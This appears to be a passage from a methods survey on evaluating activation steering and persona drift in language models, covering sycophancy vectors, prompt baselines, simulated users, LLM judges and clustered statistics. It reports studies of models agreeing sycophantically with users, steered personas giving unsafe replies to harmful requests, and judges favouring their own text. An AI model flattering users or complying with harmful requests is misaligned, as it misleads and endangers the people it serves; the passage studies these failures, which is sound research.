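A steering vector can reduce an unwanted behaviour by reducing something broader. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) built an anti-sycophancy vector for Llama-3-8B from the difference between the model's activations before it disagreed and before it agreed. Buchan tested the model on 25 topics, including cats versus dogs and a flat versus a round Earth. For each topic, Buchan asked the model whether it agreed with a user's statement and, in a separate conversation, whether it agreed with the opposite statement.

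First asking the model about both a claim and its reverse helps distinguish sycophancy from a preference. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it usually disagreed with the reverse, which suggests a preference rather than sycophancy. On seven topics, however, it agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, and 93.2% of the time on average.

At the main steering strength, agreement on those seven topics fell by 88.9%. Agreement with false factual claims was already below 6% and hardly changed, so a test of only opinions and false claims would have made the vector look precise. But agreement with the true versions of those claims fell by 20%. The steered model became less likely to say that the Earth is round or that the Moon landing happened.

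However, the vector reduces agreement with true statements much less than it reduces sycophantic agreement. Among true statements that the model had endorsed 95.7% of the time, agreement fell by only 14.3%. This comparison is fair because agreement on the sycophantic topics started at a similar rate, 93.2%. If agreement with the true statements had started at 50%, it could have fallen less just because it had less room to fall. A random direction, tested on a subset of the items, produced a difference of 7.3 points between the two kinds of agreement, compared with 74.6 for the real vector, so the pattern comes from the vector's specific direction.

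The effect also depended on the wording of the prompt. The main prompt told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, the model agreed with the sycophantic statements only 5% of the time even without steering, so an anti-sycophancy vector could reduce that agreement very little. Steering at half the main strength still reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. Buchan reports a fall of only 3% with the casual prompt, and suggests that the casual setting partly protects factual agreement. The size of that protection is uncertain, because the strength sweep with the casual prompt implies a fall of roughly 13% at the same strength. These results also come from only one model, because the vector had too little effect on a Mistral model to repeat the test there.

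The selectivity score from He and colleagues has the same purpose, since it penalises a model that ignores both good evidence and unsupported claims. A persona test needs a similar pair of cases. For example, a vector against flattery should reduce praise for a bad essay more than praise for a good one.

Reversing the question is another such control. Tagliabue and colleagues asked the 32B model which button was better to press and, separately, which was worse. Without steering, it always gave opposite answers. With the pain vector, it named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts. Someone who asked only which button was better would have concluded that steering made the model prefer harm.

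### Prompt baselines

An unsteered model with no special instructions is an easy baseline to beat. In an older project at Google DeepMind, Kurzeja and a co-author trained steering vectors that raised the scores of Gemini 1.5 models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by more than 10%. When they moved to an updated version of the models, the prompt-based baselines became much stronger, the vectors no longer beat them, and the project ended. An advantage over prompting can therefore disappear with one model update. But because the models changed along with the baselines, this doesn't show that better prompts would have matched the vectors on the original models.

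*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) also reports that prompting is often more effective than steering at introducing or suppressing a concept. The paper's training method for steering narrows the gap substantially but doesn't close it. However, steering resisted some adversarial prompts that defeated instructions to suppress a concept, so which method works better can depend on whether the prompts are adversarial.

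A prompted persona is also a poor guide to how a steered one will behave, as Li and colleagues found when they compared the two methods. Their full study covered 25 personas on four models and included a third method, a system prompt with five harmless example dialogues. The average percentages of unsafe replies to harmful requests were:

| Model | System prompt | Prompt with examples | Steering |
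|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3 | 5.9 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9 | 23.0 | 3.5 |

When system prompts set the persona, the ranking of personas by danger was largely similar across models, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. The rankings changed under steering, where Llama's conscientious and agreeable persona went from one of the safest to the most dangerous.

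Steering may have reversed the persona rankings simply because it was stronger than the prompts. Li and colleagues tested this by reducing the steering strength to a quarter. Llama then gave fewer unsafe replies under steering than with prompts, but the rankings were still reversed, with a correlation of −0.90 (p = 0.037). That p-value matches a test on only five personas, for which an exact calculation gives 0.083, so the evidence for a reversal at low strength is suggestive at best. When they matched the two methods for strength, the conscientious and agreeable persona still showed the reversal, but another persona did not, with 41.4% unsafe replies from the prompt and 29.5% from steering. The control therefore supports a reversal for at least one persona, but not for personas in general.

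The condition with example dialogues needed its own control, since the examples might make the model safer regardless of the persona. With neutral examples and no persona, Llama gave unsafe replies to 2.8% of requests, compared with 3.3% when nothing was added. Li and colleagues take this as confirmation that the examples reduce risk. But the difference is roughly two replies out of about 380 requests, and the 3.3% baseline left little room for improvement.

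A prompt can also test whether a vector's effect occurs without steering. Tagliabue and colleagues replayed 140 conversations in which the user insults, dismisses or manipulates the model. The model's activations moved in the pain direction, but it never chose the harmful button in 560 first choices. Steering can therefore produce behaviour that ordinary conversation does not, even when both move the model in the same direction. Tagliabue and colleagues add that the harmful option was extreme and that a model might choose a milder harm in the same conversations.

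### Settings that change the comparison

**History.** An experimenter can replay a saved conversation or let each condition generate its own. Replaying keeps the history identical, so any difference in the next reply comes from what the experimenter changed, but a steered model may have to continue from text it would never have written. Live generation avoids that problem, but by the second turn the conditions differ in both steering and history. For a two-turn test, the best method is to generate the first turn once and branch from it under several conditions. The real and sham arms in *The Pain Axis* shared their random seed, context and stored states up to the first press, so their later differences must come from whether the press removed the vector.

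A report should say whether the steering vector acts on the system prompt, the user's messages, the history or only the new reply, and whether this changes in the second turn. It should also say what happens to steered text after steering stops. In the unlabelled-button tests by Tagliabue and colleagues, earlier text stayed steered even when the software reprocessed the conversation. They point out that a model may fail to seek relief because it can't detect any while most of the context still carries the vector.

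**System messages.** Chat templates differ in how they handle system messages. If the experimenter doesn't provide one, the template for Qwen2.5 inserts a default that describes the model as a helpful assistant, so a "no persona" condition can contain a persona that the experimenter never wrote. The template for Gemma 2 does not accept system messages, so experimenters usually put the instructions in the first user message. In a two-turn test, the persona is then part of the first turn on Gemma 2 but outside the turns on Qwen2.5. The simplest way to catch these differences is to print the full text that the model receives in each condition.

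The data used to choose the steering strength should not appear in the test. Fan set the range of strengths after a pilot on three personas that were also in the main sample, and so describes the strength that matched the writing task as approximate. Buchan split the items by topic and tested 12 new topics, where the model's tendency to agree with both sides still predicted how strongly steering would affect it (r = 0.84, versus 0.88 on the original topics).

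The strength also has to suit the layer being steered. Tagliabue and colleagues calibrated the strength for the 72B model at layer 60 but steered at layer 46, which may have contributed to the model's errors on easy questions. Even on the 32B model, the usable range was narrow. At half the chosen strength, most choices stayed close to those of the unsteered model. At one and a half times the chosen strength, the photo-deletion rate fell from 95% to 40% when the photo-deletion button came first and rose to 71% when it came second. Reporting only one strength or one button order would have hidden these changes.

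**Failed replies.** Strong steering produces more replies that researchers can't score. In Fan's gratitude experiment, every reply was usable at the two lower strengths, but only 72% were usable at the highest. If the failed replies come from the personas that steering affected most, the average of the rest will misstate the effect. Researchers should keep failed replies in the results as a separate outcome.

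### A two-turn protocol

The following protocol tests whether steering changes a persona and whether the change lasts into the next reply. With 100 pairs, each made up of a first message and a test question, it requires 7,300 replies, 6,000 of them for random directions.

1. State which quantity the claim depends on: the direct effect (US − UU), the carry-over effect (SU − UU) or the total effect (SS − UU).
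2. Write harmless first messages that don't mention the trait, and test questions for the second turn. Include opposite cases, where the trait would be out of place or the correct answer is reversed. Split everything by topic into a development set and a test set.
3. Choose one chat template and one system message for all conditions, and check the full text that the model receives.
4. Use two-turn conversations from the development set to choose the layer, the steered tokens and the strength. Reject any setting that makes the model fail easy factual questions.
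5. For each test pair, generate one unsteered and one steered first reply, and save both.
6. Add the same second user message to each saved reply. Generate the second reply with steering off and on, to produce UU, US, SU and SS. Recompute the stored states of the first turn without steering in all four.
7. Run SU again with the steered states kept. The difference from the first SU run is the effect of the stored states.
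8. Repeat US and SU with 20 random directions of the same length, at the same layer and on the same tokens. If the real vector has a larger effect than all 20, the chance of that happening with another random direction is 1 in 21, or about 5%.
9. Run an unsteered conversation with the best persona prompt from the development set in the first message, and another with a neutral instruction of the same length. The difference between their second replies shows how well a prompted persona lasts.
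10. Ask each test question on its own, with and without steering, at the same settings. These are the scores that a single-turn test would have reported.
11. Score all second replies without showing the judge which condition they came from, and count unusable replies separately.
12. Publish the vector, the strength as a fraction of the typical activation length, the random seeds and the complete conversations, so that another laboratory can replay the same histories.

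## Simulated users, judges and statistics across turns

In a two-turn test, researchers can write both user messages in advance. A longer test needs someone or something to play the user at every turn, a judge that may have to read earlier replies to understand the latest, and statistics that account for replies in the same conversation being similar. The choice of user, judge or statistics can create or hide a difference between steered and unsteered conversations.

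### Fixed scripts and live users

With a fixed script, the steered and unsteered models receive the same user messages, so any difference between the conversations comes from the models' replies. But the scripted messages can stop fitting those replies. If a steered model responds to a recipe request by asking about the user's mood, the next user message may still be "How long should I bake it?" *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticises pre-written messages for producing unnatural, shallow conversations.

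A live user, normally another language model, responds to what the tested model wrote, so the user's questions differ between the two conditions from the second turn onwards. For example, a colder model may get shorter messages, which give it fewer openings to show warmth. A live user is suitable for testing what steering would do in real use, where people also react to the model, while a script isolates the effect of steering on the model itself.

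*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) simulates users live but keeps the simulator's model, prompts and settings the same for every tested model. Five experts chose the simulator by rating the realism of six candidates without knowing which was which. Their ratings don't show that another simulator would give the same results, and *TurnFlow* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated users' behavior depended on the model and persona behind them. Using more than one simulator, as Lu and colleagues did, would check whether the results depend on the choice of simulator.

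In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) combine a fixed opening with a live simulated user. They tested 20 models on 806 tasks in six domains, and gave each simulated user a private description of their needs and habits. In five domains, they saved each model's first reply to a task and had every version of the user continue from that same question and reply, so later differences between these conversations can't come from a lucky opening.

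The user affected the scores a good deal. In the health tasks, which measure how many relevant topics the model covers, the average score was 7.08 points higher with an informed, forthcoming patient than with a private, hurried one. In the finance tasks, users without a persona left after the first reply in 60% of conversations, while users with a persona did so in 7%. The conversations with a persona scored 1.9 points higher, mainly because they had more replies and the model got credit for a point it covered in any of them. A steered model could also raise its score by keeping users talking, without giving better advice.

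Deng and colleagues also score how well the model meets the user's needs, but only once the user has expressed a need and the model has had a chance to respond. This avoids penalising a model for requests it never received. In a steering test, though, a warm model might draw out difficult requests that users never make to a cold one, so the number of needs scored should appear next to the average.

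### A persona that fades only with a live partner

*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase et al., 2026) compared scripted and live partners in 3,952 nine-turn conversations. Five models played a student or an employee, usually with a prompt that gave the character ADHD traits at high, moderate or low intensity. In the live condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro played a friend who asked open questions about the day. In the scripted condition, the student received nine fixed messages with questions about lectures, group work and homework, and the employee received nine about similar situations at work.

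After turns 3, 6 and 9, the model filled in an ADHD questionnaire about itself. This happened in a separate copy of the conversation, so the answers couldn't influence later turns. Three language models that hadn't seen the persona prompt also rated the latest three turns on a matching form for observers. Both scores run from 0 to 36. In the school conversations, they changed as follows between the first and last measurements:

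| Intensity and partner | Change in self-report | Change in outside ratings |
|---|---|---|
| High, live | 0.1 | −4.0 |
| High, scripted | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Moderate, live | −0.3 | −2.8 |
| Moderate, scripted | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With a live partner, the models kept describing themselves as having the traits while showing fewer of them. A test that only asked the model about its persona or only used the script would have missed the decline.

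Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the live conversations may have moved on to subjects that gave the student fewer chances to show the traits. The script kept returning to situations in which inattention is easy to describe, so it may have prompted the traits each time. The two conditions differ in both whether the partner reacts and what the partner asks about. Instructing a live partner to raise the same three situations would separate these explanations.

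They also analysed the two conditions separately, without testing whether the declines differed. Finding a significant decline in only one condition would not establish a difference, but the published figures allow a rough check. The outside ratings fell by 1.13 points per measurement with a live partner and 0.02 with a script, each with a standard error of 0.05. The difference of 1.11 points has a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

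Self-reports also need a baseline without the persona. In a separate single-reply experiment, models told only that they were students rated themselves 18.2 on average, about the same as models given moderate ADHD instructions (18.0). The outside raters gave the student-only models 4.4.

### When one model writes both sides

Developers usually train a chat model to write the assistant's replies, not the user's messages. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) tested whether the assistant's preferences affect what the model expects a user to write. In each test message, the user says that a coin flip will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, and the text stops just before the result. A neutral predictor should give heads and tails equal probability, whichever task each stands for.

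Nguyen measures bias as the probability of the coin outcome that leads to the harmless task minus the probability of the other outcome. The 400 messages vary the order of the tasks and which side of the coin goes with which task, so a general preference for "heads" cancels out. The bias stayed near zero in models without chat training. Among chat models, it was 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.66 for Qwen 2.5 14B, so Qwen gave the harmless outcome a probability of about 83%.

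Fine-tuning the assistant also changed the predictions about the user. After training on risky financial advice, Llama's bias moved from 0.08 to −0.17, a bias towards the harmful task. The training examples contained ordinary user requests, and the model learned only from the assistant's replies.

If the same model writes both sides of a conversation, changing its persona could therefore also change the questions it receives. Nguyen's experiment used a coin flip rather than a full user message, so it doesn't show how large this effect would be. The safest design uses a different, unsteered model as the user in every condition. Herbster and colleagues used an unsteered copy of the tested model, which keeps the steering out of the user's messages, but any preferences the two copies share from training could still affect them.

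Many simulated users are chat models instructed to play a person, so they write the user's lines as their own replies. This can lead them to write as the wrong speaker. In *SPASM*, human annotators looked for conversations in which one model slipped into its partner's role, such as a client starting to give advice. They found such slips in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models, when both models used an ordinary shared transcript. They found none when the software relabelled the history for each model to show which messages were its own and which were its partner's.

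### What the judge reads

A judge can read a reply alone, a reply with its history, or the whole conversation:

| Text given to the judge | Problems it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | Wrong tone, incoherent text | The reply may make no sense without the earlier messages |
| Reply and history | Contradictions, repetition, forgotten instructions | The history can influence the score |
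| Whole conversation | A slip at any point | One verdict doesn't show when the change happened |

*Drift No More?* (2025) uses the second format and adds a reference reply. The judge rates the new reply from 1 to 5 on how well it matches the reference, given the user's profile and the dialogue history. The reference gives the judge a fixed standard, but someone has to write a suitable one for each turn.

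The conversation history can influence the score because it may contain the trait the judge is scoring. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) studies a similar problem in groups of models, where the same background information can change both an answer and the judge's rating of it. The paper measures the two changes separately.

This matters most for carry-over, because the SU and UU cells have different first replies. Suppose the judge rates the second SU reply 40 out of 100 for flattery when shown the flattering first reply, but 28 when shown the ordinary first reply from UU. The second reply is the same in both cases, so the 12-point difference comes from the judge's context. An experimenter can measure this effect by having the judge score each second reply after both histories, though a reply may fit badly after a history it wasn't written for. Scoring the second replies alone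 is another check.

A judge's earlier verdicts can also affect its later ones. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had 12 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready to use, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. The earlier verdicts changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and five had as much effect as fifty. Temkit describes this as a pull towards the majority of the earlier verdicts, but the paper defines a positive score as conformity and reports a negative average, so the direction is unclear. Starting a new context for every item avoids the effect, whichever direction it takes.

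Judges of whole conversations need checking in every condition, because a judge that is accurate where a problem is common can produce mostly false alarms where it is rare. In *SPASM*, human annotators found a slip in 97% of the ordinary transcripts that the judge flagged. With the relabelled histories, the judge still flagged between 3% and 24% of conversations, although the annotators found no slips there.

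Models also tend to favour their own text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had each of eight models judge medical conversations generated by itself and by the others. Judges favoured their own conversations at two, four, six and eight turns, and this preference did not change consistently with length. The bias could affect Deng and colleagues' results, because GPT-6 Luna did most of the judging and OpenAI's models took the first four places for meeting users' needs. Those models may also be better at this, and using a judge from another company would help separate the two explanations.

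If the judge compares replies in pairs, their order can also affect its verdict. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) randomises the order for every comparison. In a steering test, the pair would be the steered and unsteered replies from the same turn.

### Turning a conversation into a number

The final-turn score is the trait score of the last reply. The slope, as in the role-vector study, is the average change in the score per turn. The first turn of failure is the first turn in which the score crosses a limit set in advance. These measures can disagree, as in three invented conversations where 100 means fully in character and a score below 50 counts as failure:

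| Scores in turns 1–5 | Final score | Slope per turn | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 80, 80, 20 | 20 | −12 | turn 5 |
| 80, 65, 50, 35, 20 | 20 | −15 | turn 4 |
| 80, 20, 80, 80, 80 | 80 | +6 | turn 2 |

The final score doesn't distinguish the first two conversations. The third has a positive slope and a perfect recovery, but it failed earliest. The first failure is the right measure if even one harmful reply is unacceptable. The slope is better for measuring gradual fading if the change is roughly linear, and the final score is enough if only the end state matters.

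Some conversations end without failing, so their time of failure is unknown, or "censored" in statistical terms. *Time-To-Inconsistency* reports a median of 4.2 rounds before failure for the conversations that drifted most. For those that drifted least, it reports "7.8+" because they usually hadn't failed by the limit of about eight rounds. Treating 7.8 as an exact time would understate how long they lasted. Bogdanov and colleagues instead report the average number of steps completed without failure within their 20-step limit, which doesn't require guessing what would happen after it.

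A fourth measure, which needs no judge, is the embedding distance that *SPASM* uses to compare a character's later answers with its first ones. The character answers questions about its values, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. The distance is 0 when the embeddings point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Adding up the distances over the turns gives a total for the conversation.

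However, it measures whether the persona is stable, not whether it is correct. If steering makes a model hostile before its first answers and the model stays hostile, the measure will show little drift. Because it relies on the character's answers about itself, it could also miss the fading that outside raters saw in the ADHD conversations.

### Turns are not independent

Replies in one conversation resemble each other because they share a scenario, a user and a history. Suppose there are m scored turns per conversation and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between conversations. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the variance of an average:

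design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 40 conversations of 10 turns and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between replies in the same conversation, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 400 replies therefore give as much information about the average as 400 / 5.5 ≈ 73 independent replies, and the correct confidence interval is √5.5 ≈ 2.3 times as wide as one that treats them as independent. Doubling the length of each conversation would raise the effective sample size only from 73 to 76, while doubling the number of conversations would raise it to 145.

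The loss is just as large in real data. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers provide about as much information as 407 independent ones.

Researchers can also calculate the error directly from the scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

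where SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of replies, and s̄ is their mean score. The sum covers every pair of different replies from the same conversation, counted in both orders. If replies in a conversation tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) analysed 202 conversations between people and chatbots and found 81 significant associations between turn-level measures and manipulation labels when treating turns as independent. Only 47 remained significant after correcting for dependence between turns, a drop of 42%. In held-out data, 57% of the findings that survived correction held up, compared with 30% of those that didn't. The data came from only five users, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Schessl also surveyed about 30 papers with turn-level statistics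 and found that 26 made no correction.

Resampling whole conversations is a simple way to get a valid interval. If there are 40 conversations, the researcher draws 40 from them at random with replacement, keeps all the turns of each, and recalculates the result. The researcher repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. If several conversations share a scenario, the researcher should resample the scenarios instead. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) resampled pairs of speakers together with their conversations, which made its intervals about 1.5 times as wide.

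Pairing by scenario recovers some precision. The researcher runs every scenario with and without steering, subtracts one score from the other, and analyses the differences. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 in both conditions and a correlation of 0.7 across scenarios, the standard deviation of the differences is

√(20² + 20² − 2 × 0.7 × 20 × 20) ≈ 15.5

compared with 28.3 if the conditions used unrelated scenarios. The paired test needs only 30% as many scenarios for the same precision. Any remaining correlation also has to come from the differences, as in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026). That paper found that even 12,032 exam questions could not separate five or six of nine neighbouring pairs of top models, after allowing for similarity within subjects.

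### Conversations that end early

Conversations that end early can distort the per-turn averages in steering tests, as they could in Lu and colleagues' drift curves. If 50 of 100 conversations score 80 at every turn, and the other 50 score 40 and end after the fifth turn, the average rises from 60 to 80 at the sixth turn, although no conversation's score changed. If steering makes more users leave, the steered and unsteered conversations that remain at later turns have been selected differently, so comparing their averages can mislead.

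A fixed script avoids this by continuing to the planned end. With live users, a researcher can record why each conversation ended and count any that ended in failure as failed at every later turn. Recording the reason helps distinguish a failed persona from a technical stop, which can look the same, as when replies hit the length limit in the role-vector study.

For the time to first failure, the Kaplan–Meier method uses each conversation for as long as it lasts. At every turn, it multiplies the share that has survived so far by the share of remaining conversations that don't fail. Suppose two of ten conversations fail in the first turn and one of the remaining eight in the second. Three users then leave without a failure, and one of the last four conversations fails in the third turn. The estimated share without a failure is

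8/10 × 7/8 × 3/4 = 0.525

or 52.5%. Counting the three departures as successes would give 60%, and leaving them out would give 43%. The method assumes that the users who left were no more likely to see a failure than those who stayed. If they left because the model was becoming strange, 52.5% is too high.

When the reason for missing scores is unknown, a researcher can calculate the result under the best and worst assumptions. Temkit couldn't classify 7% of the verdicts, so the effect of −0.17 standard deviations could be anywhere from −0.03 to −0.32, depending on how those verdicts would have turned out.

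### Many comparisons, and claims of no difference

Testing four measures at each of ten turns gives 40 chances of a false positive. If the tests were independent and steering had no effect, the chance of at least one result with p < 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The best protection is to choose one measure and one turn before looking at the data.

If all 40 tests matter, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Schessl used, is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

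A non-significant result doesn't show that two conditions are equivalent, because a small experiment can miss a large effect. To support a claim of no carry-over, a researcher must first decide how large a difference would matter, say five points, and show that the plausible differences are all smaller. The usual test requires the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −5 and +5.

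With the paired standard deviation of 15.5 and an observed difference of 2 points, 40 scenarios give an interval from about −2 to 6. The difference isn't significant, but the experiment can't rule out an effect larger than five points. With 100 scenarios and the same observed difference, the interval would run from about −0.6 to 4.6, which supports equivalence within five points.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that editing the simulated users' typing changed the rate at which the test detected failures by −1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to 1.4. This is good evidence that the edits made a difference of less than five points, but it doesn't rule out a drop of four.
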